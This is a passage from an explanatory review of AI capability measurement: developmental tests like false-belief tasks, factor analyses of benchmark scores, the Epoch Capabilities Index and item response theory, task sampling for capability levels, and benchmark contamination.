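According to the abstract, all the models underperformed on visual and spatial tasks. Each model did score lower on these tasks than on algebra, but ChatGPT's 75% was no worse than the students' 74%. The visual and spatial percentages seem to come from about 12 problems, so one more correct answer would raise a score by about eight points.

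Newer models show a sharper contrast between abilities. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks for children aged 5 to 12. GPT 5.3 got every mathematics question in the item-by-item comparison right, but no model did much better than chance at mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has been turned).

*Species of Mind* also shows how much the format of a problem can matter. In another of its tests, each row and column of a four-by-four grid must contain one square, one triangle, one circle and one cross, and the test-taker has to work out which shape is missing from a cell. On the easiest of these problems, five-year-olds scored 46% and eight-year-olds 87%. ChatGPT scored 25% when the researchers uploaded the problems as a PDF and 100% when they used screenshots.

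The researchers placed ChatGPT and Gemini at the level of "principle-based" thought, which their theory dates to adolescence, and described DeepSeek's profile as "adolescent-like". They also converted the results to IQs of 119 for ChatGPT, 113 for Gemini, 88 for Grok and 87 for DeepSeek. Grok's IQ is hard to reconcile with its test score, which was higher than that of university students with an average IQ of 112. The four models' IQs average about 102, so the researchers may have scaled them against one another instead of against people. In that case, Grok's 88 would only show that it scored below the average of the four models.

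*Species of Mind* also claims that the general factor in the models looks identical to the human one. Four models are too few for this kind of analysis, so the researchers simulated 300 more from those four. They built a common factor into the simulation, so finding one afterwards is not independent evidence.

Their follow-up, *Profiles of Mind* (2026), reports the same broad pattern, with perfect results on language and weaker ones on visual and spatial tasks. It also says that the models "denied having high AGI" when the researchers asked them to rate themselves. Such self-ratings are poor evidence of a model's general capability, because its training data include many people's opinions about what AI can't do.

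### False beliefs and a transparent bag

A false-belief task tests whether a child understands that people can believe things that aren't true. In one version, a girl finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the girl thinks is inside. Most children begin to pass such tasks at around four.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski concluded that the best language models did about as well as nine-year-olds on theory-of-mind tasks. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He changed small details of Kosinski's stories, including one in which a girl finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate.

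The final version of Kosinski's paper, from 2024, used a stricter test. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't recall the wording from their training data. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to pass. A GPT-3.5 model that had done as well as nine-year-olds in the first version of the paper passed only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

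The age of six also depends on the scoring. A model that answers each version correctly 96.5% of the time, with independent errors, gets all eight right about 75% of the time (0.965⁸). Kosinski took the children's results from earlier studies, which had their own tasks and scoring rules. If those studies were more lenient, the age of six could be too low.

Both papers are now out of date, since the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested later models with games instead of stories, partly because a model might solve the stories without representing anyone's beliefs. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that accounted for how the employee might be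 predicting its moves. GPT-5 earned about as much as a group of 67 adults, but GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at three different depths. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models tend to favour some of the usual names. GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and did better than the human players. It couldn't have done this by remembering a famous story, as it might on a classic false-belief test, so the result is better evidence that it can anticipate others. But the human players were adults and the study used two strategic games, so the result can't be used to assign GPT-5 a developmental age.

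### Abilities that children acquire early and late

If a system had developed as a child does, abilities that appear in infancy should be easier for it than those that appear in adolescence. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this on 230 models that accept both images and text. Psychologists use "core knowledge" to mean a basic understanding of things like objects, space and other people that humans have very early, perhaps from birth.

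The researchers wrote 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, which they assigned to Piaget's sensorimotor, concrete operational and formal operational stages. For example, to test whether a model knows that hidden objects still exist, they used videos in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then moves the cups around. The model has to say where the ball is.

| Ability | Stage assigned | People | GPT-4o |
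|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | sensorimotor | 88% | 53% |
| Seeing from another person's position | concrete operational | 92% | 43% |
| Understanding what others want | formal operational | 82% | 85% |
| Reasoning about mechanical systems | formal operational | 88% | 78% |
| Using tools | formal operational | 92% | 97% |

Across all 12 abilities, people averaged 84%, 86% and 87% on the three stages, while GPT-4o averaged 71%, 57% and 87%. Li and colleagues found that larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones at most of the early abilities, and worse at taking another person's perspective. They concluded that models can do well at advanced tasks without the basic knowledge that supports those tasks in people.

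The unevenness is clear, but its connection with age is less clear. Toddlers can use a spoon and work out which food someone else prefers, yet the researchers placed tool use and understanding what others want in the formal operational stage, the last one. If we move both to an earlier stage, the last stage contains only mechanical reasoning, on which GPT-4o did worse than people.

Seven of the 30 models in the main table have an almost opposite profile. QVQ-72B, for example, scores 83% on perspective-taking and 31% on understanding what others want. Either these models are very different from the rest or the table has some numbers in the wrong columns. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

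### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does with it and can suffer from tiredness or distraction. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and that a fair comparison needs to place similar constraints on both. ChatGPT's trouble with the PDF is a good example of such a failure, because the model solved the same problems when they were presented as screenshots.

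Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford and one of the researchers behind LEVANTE-bench, argued in 2023 that people who evaluate language models could learn from research on infants. Infants can't say what they know, so researchers have to design simple tasks that reveal an ability, with controls that rule out other ways of succeeding.

A model can also perform well without having the competence the test is meant to measure. GPT-3.5 answered correctly about the closed bag, but its answer about the transparent one suggests that it was following the label rather than working out what the girl could see.

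Unrestricted use of the distinction lets a model's supporters blame every failure on the format and its critics attribute every success to a clue in the wording. Anyone who proposes such an explanation should therefore specify the obstacle or clue, remove it, and check whether the result changes.

Sohail and colleagues asked some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, and its predictions were better than chance, so the model probably had some ability that the ordinary prompt hadn't brought out. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were worse than chance, so the higher payoff is not good evidence that it understood the employer.

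Help during a test can also give away the answer. When *Species of Mind* tested a grid problem with two possible solutions, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek first chose one solution and switched to "undecidable" only after feedback, but the table lists their score as 100%. For a fair comparison, children would need the same feedback and a second chance to answer.

### Which objections to stages carry over

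Brainerd's charge of circularity applies to models as much as to children. Wang and colleagues say that the advanced cognitive abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 partly explain their good results on other tasks. But the evidence for those abilities is also a set of test answers, so Wang and colleagues are explaining one group of scores with another. Researchers may eventually be better able to avoid this circularity with models than with children, because they can inspect a model's internal activity and change it to see what happens.

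Uneven performance across tasks, which psychologists call décalage in children, is an even bigger problem for models. GPT-4 scored 90% on CogLM's written conservation questions, while its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 50% on Li and colleagues' image and video conservation questions. CogLM corrected its scores for guessing, but Li and colleagues did not. The questions also differ in more than their format, so we can't tell exactly what caused the gap. But "concrete operational" would be a misleading label for a model that answers conservation questions well in text but often gets them wrong in images and videos.

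The objection about age and correlation also applies to AI models, with size and training in place of age. Two abilities can rise together across models just because both improve in larger and newer ones, so a better test would compare models of similar size and training.

Whether models acquire abilities in a fixed order is a separate question that needs new evidence. A child handles objects for years before reading about them, but a model may process a nursery rhyme and a physics textbook in the same part of its training. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, call this the difference between "growing up" and "scaling up". They think learning simple abilities first might make models more reliable, but acknowledge that intelligence may not have to develop as it does in people.

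The two large benchmarks give conflicting results about which abilities are easier for models. CogLM's scores generally fall from the earlier stages to the later ones, while GPT-4o did best on the last stage of the other benchmark. Neither result shows the order in which a model acquired its abilities, because both come from finished models. To find that order, researchers would have to test versions saved during training and state in advance which ability should come first. They should also leave out pairs in which one task contains the other, since those would appear in order anyway.

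Wang and colleagues also tested which abilities depend on others by telling GPT-3.5 that it lacked one, for example that it had "not yet formed a sense of empathy", and observing which other scores fell. The drops may only show how the model plays a character. *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which language models imitated children's weaker performance on theory-of-mind tasks. A model's apparent age can therefore depend on the role the tester assigns it.

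Critics of Piaget also noted that children may give a wrong answer because they misjudge what the adult wants. Something similar may have happened when *Species of Mind* gave four chatbots arguments with too little information to reach a conclusion. Three of them did not choose "I can't decide". The explanation the models generated was that many earlier questions had a definite answer. This is plausible, but a model's account of its own mistakes needs checking. Testers could check it by putting the undecidable questions first.

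The debate about whether to require an explanation changes more when the test is given to a language model. Some children understand conservation but can't explain it. Language models rarely have that difficulty, but they can produce a fluent justification for a wrong answer, so an explanation is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a six-year-old.

Unlike children taking the classic developmental tests, a language model has probably seen the tests before, along with their correct answers and decades of discussion about them. *Understanding Large Language Models* considers it likely that GPT-4's training data included the theory-of-mind tasks from earlier studies. New stories prevent a model from recalling the exact words, but it may still recognise the plot. The character in a classic false-belief story is nearly always wrong, so a model could pass by learning that pattern.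 Researchers can detect this by including stories where the character is right.

### Developmental tests without stages

Developmental tests can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe in developmental stages. Tan and colleagues used six of them to compare AI models with 1,547 children in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The tests covered mathematics, matrices, theory of mind, mental rotation, vocabulary and sentence understanding. Tan and colleagues did not assign a stage or an age to any model.

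Their tasks contain questions of graded difficulty, so the children didn't all have to answer the same ones. In the basic version of the statistical model that the researchers used, the chance that a child answers a question correctly depends on the difference between the child's ability (*θ*) and the question's difficulty (*δ*):

P(correct) = e^(*θ* − *δ*) ÷ (1 + e^(*θ* − *δ*))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The researchers also adjusted for guessing. This method lets them place a seven-year-old who answered easy questions and an eleven-year-old who answered hard ones on the same scale.

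Researchers can also use the method to check whether models and children find the same questions hard, which a single age would hide. The correlations between difficulty for models and difficulty for children were mostly positive but small. Compared with the models, children did relatively well at addition and badly at fractions. They also found it easier to rotate flat shapes than solid ones, whereas the models found solid ones easier. When the order of difficulty differs this much, a model and a child with the same total score may have quite different abilities.

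Wrong answers are also informative. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models made errors similar to those of lower-ability children, while larger models' errors were closer to those of higher-ability children. In vocabulary and matrices, the pattern depended more on the particular model. A researcher could test these results by using them to predict which mistakes a given model will make on new fraction problems.

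Tan and colleagues asked each question at least ten times and changed the order of the answer options between runs so that the order wouldn't affect the results. They also tried many prompts before choosing a simple one for all the models, because step-by-step instructions often made the smaller models worse. But they shrank every image to 512 by 512 pixels and limited how much text a model could produce, and either restriction might have lowered some scores. Testing mental rotation again with larger images would be an easy way to find out whether shrinking the images contributed to the poor results.

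Controls can also separate understanding from shortcuts. Li and colleagues took 45 of their questions and changed each picture or video so that the same question had the opposite answer. A model that understands the situation should get both versions right, while one that relies on a familiar pattern will tend to give the old answer to the new version. Most models did better than chance on both versions, but not as well as people. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions. An average over the original questions alone would have hidden this failure.

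## Results across many tasks and the case for a general factor

When a model does well on a chemistry test, its results on tests in law, programming and translation are evidence of how broad its ability is, unless the chemistry score already predicted them.

AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was only a little higher for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for pairs from different categories (0.68). Some researchers interpret this pattern as a general factor like the one psychologists find in people's test scores.

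### From a table of scores to a factor

Suppose that five models take three tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | General factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 40 | −1.0 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | −1.3 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 60 | 0.3 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 50 | 0.8 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 70 | 1.3 |

Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, and coding and reading have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. The weights are 0.59 for mathematics and 0.57 for each of the others, and this sum accounts for 84% of the variance in the table. The last column gives each model's score on this sum, in standard deviations from the average.

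A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The loadings are 0.94 for mathematics and 0.91 for both coding and reading. The 16% of the variance that the factor doesn't explain includes differences such as model D being much better at coding than at reading.

Factor analysis in the strict sense is slightly different, because it models only the variance that tests share and treats the rest as specific to each test. With either method, analysts have to decide how many factors to keep. A common check is parallel analysis, which runs the same calculation on a table of random numbers of the same shape and keeps only the factors larger than chance would produce.

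Suppose a fourth test has each model control a robot arm that folds laundry, and models A to E score 70, 45, 20, 45 and 70. These scores have a correlation of exactly zero with those on each of the other three tests. The largest component now accounts for only 63% of the variance, but its weight on laundry is zero, so the last column of the table stays the same. An analyst could still call this component a general factor, although it is useless for predicting how well a model folds laundry.

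### What the studies found

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Comprehension accounted for the most shared variance, 33%, according to the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). It also correlated with reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43), so the three factors were not independent. Because 29 models is a small sample for factor analysis, Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method as a check.

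Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023; journal publication 2024) used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. Its evidence for a single factor was mixed, though it is often cited as proof of one. Parallel analysis pointed to one factor, but a one-factor statistical model fitted the data badly, scoring 0.814 on an index where researchers usually want about 0.95. A two-factor model didn't fit well either, and its factors had a correlation of 0.78.

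Ilić and Gignac then tried a bifactor model. Such a model traces each result to a general factor that affects every test and a specific factor that affects only one group of tests, and it assumes that these are uncorrelated (*AI Cartography*, 2026). Their specific factor covered knowledge, reading and writing. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. This is good evidence that one dimension dominates, but not that it is the only one. Their subtitle leaves open whether the models have intelligence or achievement, meaning what they have learned.

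In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in Danish, where one component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests.

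Three other studies also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers the most models, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest share of variance explained by one factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis supports up to three.

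| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (of shared variance) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the methods differ and using fewer tests tends to increase the first component's share of the variance. Even if five tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variance, compared with about 8% for twelve. The 90% comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks, two of which test mathematics. The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge.

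### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examined the variation in scores that the general factor doesn't explain. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than real results would.

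The first component explained about half the variance. All of its main weights were positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI connects this pattern with Anthropic's known focus on coding and on agents, systems that carry out tasks with many steps.

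### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A table of average scores treats all tests alike, although a pass on a hard one is more impressive than a pass on an easy one. Item response theory takes this into account. The formula that Tan and colleagues used for children and models belongs to this family, and gives the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability (*θ*) and the question's difficulty (*δ*). A common extension adds the question's discrimination (*a*), which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

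P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *δ*)))

Suppose a strong model has an ability of 1, a weak model has an ability of −1, and two questions each have a difficulty of 0.

| | Question with *a* = 0.5 | Question with *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the strong model is right | 62% | 88% |
| Chance that the weak model is right | 38% | 12% |
| Ratio of the two chances | 1.6 | 7.4 |

If a tester doesn't know which of the two models is answering, a correct answer to the first question multiplies the odds that it is the strong one by 1.6, and a correct answer to the second multiplies them by 7.4. A very easy question, with a difficulty of −5 and a discrimination of 1, hardly helps because both models succeed at least 98% of the time. A benchmark that every new model passes is similarly poor at distinguishing between them.

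Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a computer looks for the values that best fit all the observed results at once. Some versions give each model several abilities, and each question its own weight for each ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* uses three abilities, although using two, or more than three, sometimes predicted results better.

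### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, and on research supported by Google DeepMind. Each model gets one ability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. These three values predict the model's percentage score on that benchmark.

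This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose an old model took benchmarks P and Q, a middle one took Q and R, and a new one took R and S. The old and new models can still be compared because the middle model's results show how much harder R is than Q. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a value.

The method does not fix the unit or the zero point, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A value on this scale has no meaning on its own, but Epoch AI also publishes the benchmark scores behind it. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has a value of about 142, and it scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

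Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026. The blogger thezvi called them "neck and neck" in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A month earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra jointly first in *The Epoch Brief*, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166.

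Small differences between these values mean little. In a table that runs to early August, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a value of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). A model's value can also change after publication, even if nobody has tested it again, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Fable 5.1 a value of 164, two points less than in October.

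It also matters which version of the index a value comes from. According to the online entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has an internal version with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, and the values from that version are not directly comparable with the public ones. OpenAI also reports its own version.

### Why a position on the scale is not a level

The ECI's two fixed points are AI models, so the scale doesn't show where skilled adults would fall, and nobody can tell whether a value of 166 amounts to "Expert" as Morris and colleagues define it. Even with results from people, one scale might not suit both people and models, because the formula assumes the same order of difficulty for everyone, and Tan and colleagues found that different questions are hard for children and for models.

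A model can lead an index like the ECI and still fall short of an ordinary professional standard. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI described in *We tried to automate Epoch* how they tested models on work they regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They judged the results as they would judge a colleague's, and the best models averaged 65%. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard for an employee. These tasks come from one small organisation, so they can't establish how the models would do in other jobs.

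A single general value can also hide differences in a model's ability across fields. Lee reported a general value of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 had a lower general value than Astra but a higher value for software engineering, at 167. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

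Another difficulty is that the scale's spacing depends on how the formula expresses ability. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But replacing *θ* with e^*θ* and rewriting the curve to match leaves every predicted score the same, while equally spaced abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a related objection to claims about how fast AI is improving, because such claims need a scale that is linear in capability. Levels are less vulnerable to this problem, because a cut-off only requires systems to be ranked in the right order.

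### Does a common factor mean a general ability?

Scores on different benchmarks can rise together because some models are larger, newer or trained with more resources. Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder comes in six sizes, with ECI values from 87 for the smallest to 119 for the largest. Nearly all benchmark scores will rise together across those six models. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Epoch AI gives the same warning about training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and release date, because models from 2019 and 2025 will rank the same way on almost any test.

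A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 with each other and 0.8 with the logarithm of training compute. Among models with equal compute, the correlation between them would be:

(0.73 − 0.8²) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0.25

The 0.8 is a guess, but it is clear that benchmarks can agree strongly across all models and only weakly among models of similar size and date, which are the ones people usually want to compare.

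This doesn't refute general ability, however. More compute might produce a general ability, which then raises every score. In that case, adjusting for compute would remove the effect the researcher is looking for.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI treats the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's models became outstanding at agentic coding but not at advanced mathematics.

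Training a model further on a single skill and seeing which other scores rise would be more informative than another table of scores. If training in law also improves chemistry and planning, that is evidence of a deep ability. If only law improves, the common factor probably reflects what developers choose to train. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether it correlates with the rest, but adds that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

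Models are also not independent cases. Public leaderboards list many versions of the same few base models, which share training data and therefore strengths. Suppose a sample of 600 models consists of 60 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 between members of a family. By the formula for grouped questions, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the sample provides only as much information as about 73 unrelated models. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping one model per family, but this leaves a much smaller sample.

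The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75% factor partly as a sign of a fault in current testing, because the factor suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that AI research doesn't yet have the wide range of tests this kind of analysis needs, and that psychologists took decades to develop theirs. It cites the disagreement between Burnell's three factors and Ilić's single factor as a symptom of this gap. The limited range of tests is a strong objection to calling the factor general, since the laundry example shows that a factor can explain most of the variation in a table of scores and still leave out an ability completely.

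Factor analysis also can't detect weaknesses that all models share. If every model scores near zero on a task, there is little variation to correlate with scores on other tasks. The models in LEVANTE-bench did little better than chance at mental rotation, so a factor analysis of only those models would reveal almost nothing about that ability. Such shared failures matter as much to a claim about a general level as failures that only some models have.

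Finally, a pattern across models may not hold within any one of them. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up makes more. Similarly, mathematics and coding scores may rise together across models even though extra training on code makes one model worse at mathematics. To find out whether a system has one general ability, researchers have to study how its own results change, for example during training.

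### What a factor can still predict

A factor can be useful for prediction without being a cause. Doctors use age to estimate many risks without assuming that it is a single bodily mechanism. Ho and colleagues used their capability score to predict METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Single benchmarks usually predicted it less well, explaining a median of 62% of the variance, according to notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A few did better, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so that may have been luck.

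Predictions for an individual test remain rough. In Ilić and Gignac's results, the average loading of 0.81 leaves about 34% of the variance in a typical test unexplained. If models' scores on that test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the typical prediction error is 15 × √0.34, or about 9 points. That is accurate enough to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to certify that a model has passed. The estimate also applies only to tests and models like those in the sample, and finding out how far it extends requires results on new tasks.

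### Choosing tasks that represent the level

A level such as "does most office work as well as a skilled adult" refers to a range of tasks, and the tests should represent that range. This requires a list of the tasks, which doesn't exist for cognition as a whole. O*NET, a government database of occupations and what people do in them, is a partial list for paid work in the United States. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis used O*NET to build six indices for fields such as law, finance and medicine, weighting each skill by how often it occurs in the field.

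In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose fields from O*NET or by their share of the economy, because the most advanced models will have their effect in a few fields where expensive intelligence is worth paying for. They therefore built their benchmark from 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and left out industries such as government and real estate.

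Both choices are reasonable for different purposes. GDPx may be the better way to follow progress at the frontier, but a high score on it can't support a capability level for work in general, because its tasks come from only part of that work. Weighting can also change a conclusion. A model that passes 90% of legal tasks and 30% of care-planning tasks averages 60% if the two count equally, but 42% if they are weighted by their share of the work and care planning makes up 80% of it.

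Once there is a list of tasks, the tester should sample at random within each category so that rare but important kinds aren't missed. Choosing tasks for convenience introduces bias. Hong and colleagues observe that benchmarks often contain only tasks with answers that are easy to grade. This excludes tasks that call for taste or judgement, which may be much of what an expert does.

The number of tasks a tester needs depends on how strict the level is. Suppose the "very high percentage" Morris and colleagues expect is 95%. A tester who draws 59 tasks at random and sees a system pass all of them can be 95% confident that it would pass at least 95% of the list. If the system fails one, the tester needs 93 tasks in total to reach the same conclusion. Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI's tests of its own work used 11 tasks. Passing all of 11 randomly drawn tasks would support, with the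 same confidence, a pass rate of only about 76% or more.

Current suites largely omit some abilities, however many tasks they contain. In most benchmarks the system starts each task afresh, so the results can't show whether it would learn a job over several months, remember a client's preferences and stop repeating its early mistakes. A test of this would need to measure improvement over a long series of related tasks, preferably with new human employees tested alongside the system.

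Social ability is also hard to judge from the scores. On the platform Arena, people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. This measures their preferences, but not whether a model can calm an angry customer or keep a team working together, where each reply changes what the other person does next. Testing those skills requires people or realistic simulations of them, and several judges, since even skilled adults will disagree about what went well.

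Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks from their levels, but a claim that a system can do any human job has to include them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports results on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, the score rose only from 56.3% to 69.9% between the same two Fable versions, so the coding gain was a poor guide to the robotics gain. Fable 5.2 reportedly also improved on robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. If outside testers confirm this, it would be some evidence for the "deep" explanation, though the simulation leaves out problems that physical robots face, such as worn joints and wet floors.

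## Results on held-out and new tasks

A claim that a model does well on tasks it never trained on is hard to check because the developers of the leading models rarely publish their training data. Those data come largely from the internet, where many benchmarks are also available, so contamination can be accidental.

Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and can solve a share *p* of the others by itself:

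score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

A model that has memorised 20% of the answers and can solve 60% of the other questions scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, which is 8 points too high. If it could solve 95% of the other questions, it would score 96%, only 1 point too high. Contamination therefore adds most to the scores of weaker models, and a strong model's score may barely change even if its training data included much of the test.

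### Copies, paraphrases and practice questions

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models, which have had only the first, general phase of training, can reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for those questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Giving no credit may overcorrect, because a model might be able to solve a question it has also memorised. In the example above, it would lower the score from 68% to 48%, whereas excluding the memorised questions would give the correct 60%.

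Developers can search their training data for copies of benchmark questions, usually by looking for matching runs of words. *IronLLM* (2026), which introduces a set of small models for robots and similar devices, combines this with a search for passages of similar meaning. On most benchmarks, removing the suspect questions changed the models' scores by no more than 2.5 points, and a few scores rose. The small changes are reassuring only if the search found nearly all the copies, because a missed paraphrase would stay in both versions of the test.

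A search for shared words would also miss a test question that appears in the training data in another language. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines this problem.

Outsiders who can't see the training data have to look for signs that the model has memorized the questions. One method measures the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of a question, which tends to be higher for text from its training data. According to the same paper, this signal can be weak in modern models, and small changes in wording can reverse the result. Another method hides a part of the question that can't be deduced from the rest, such as a wrong answer option, and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the missing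 parts correctly much more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated questions. But they sometimes guessed correctly on the new questions too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a few correct guesses don't prove contamination.

A third approach uses only scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that compares scores across benchmarks to find a benchmark whose scores became inflated after its release.

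In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), detectors of this kind solved only 201 of 335 detection challenges (60%), so a clean result from a detector is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without leaving any trace of the test questions, either by training it on thousands of similar problems or by saving many versions during training and releasing the one with the best benchmark score. An agent with web access can look up the questions and answers during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination. Testers can detect these lookups by reading the log of pages the agent visited, but they need new tasks to detect the effect of training on similar problems.

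### Writing an old test again

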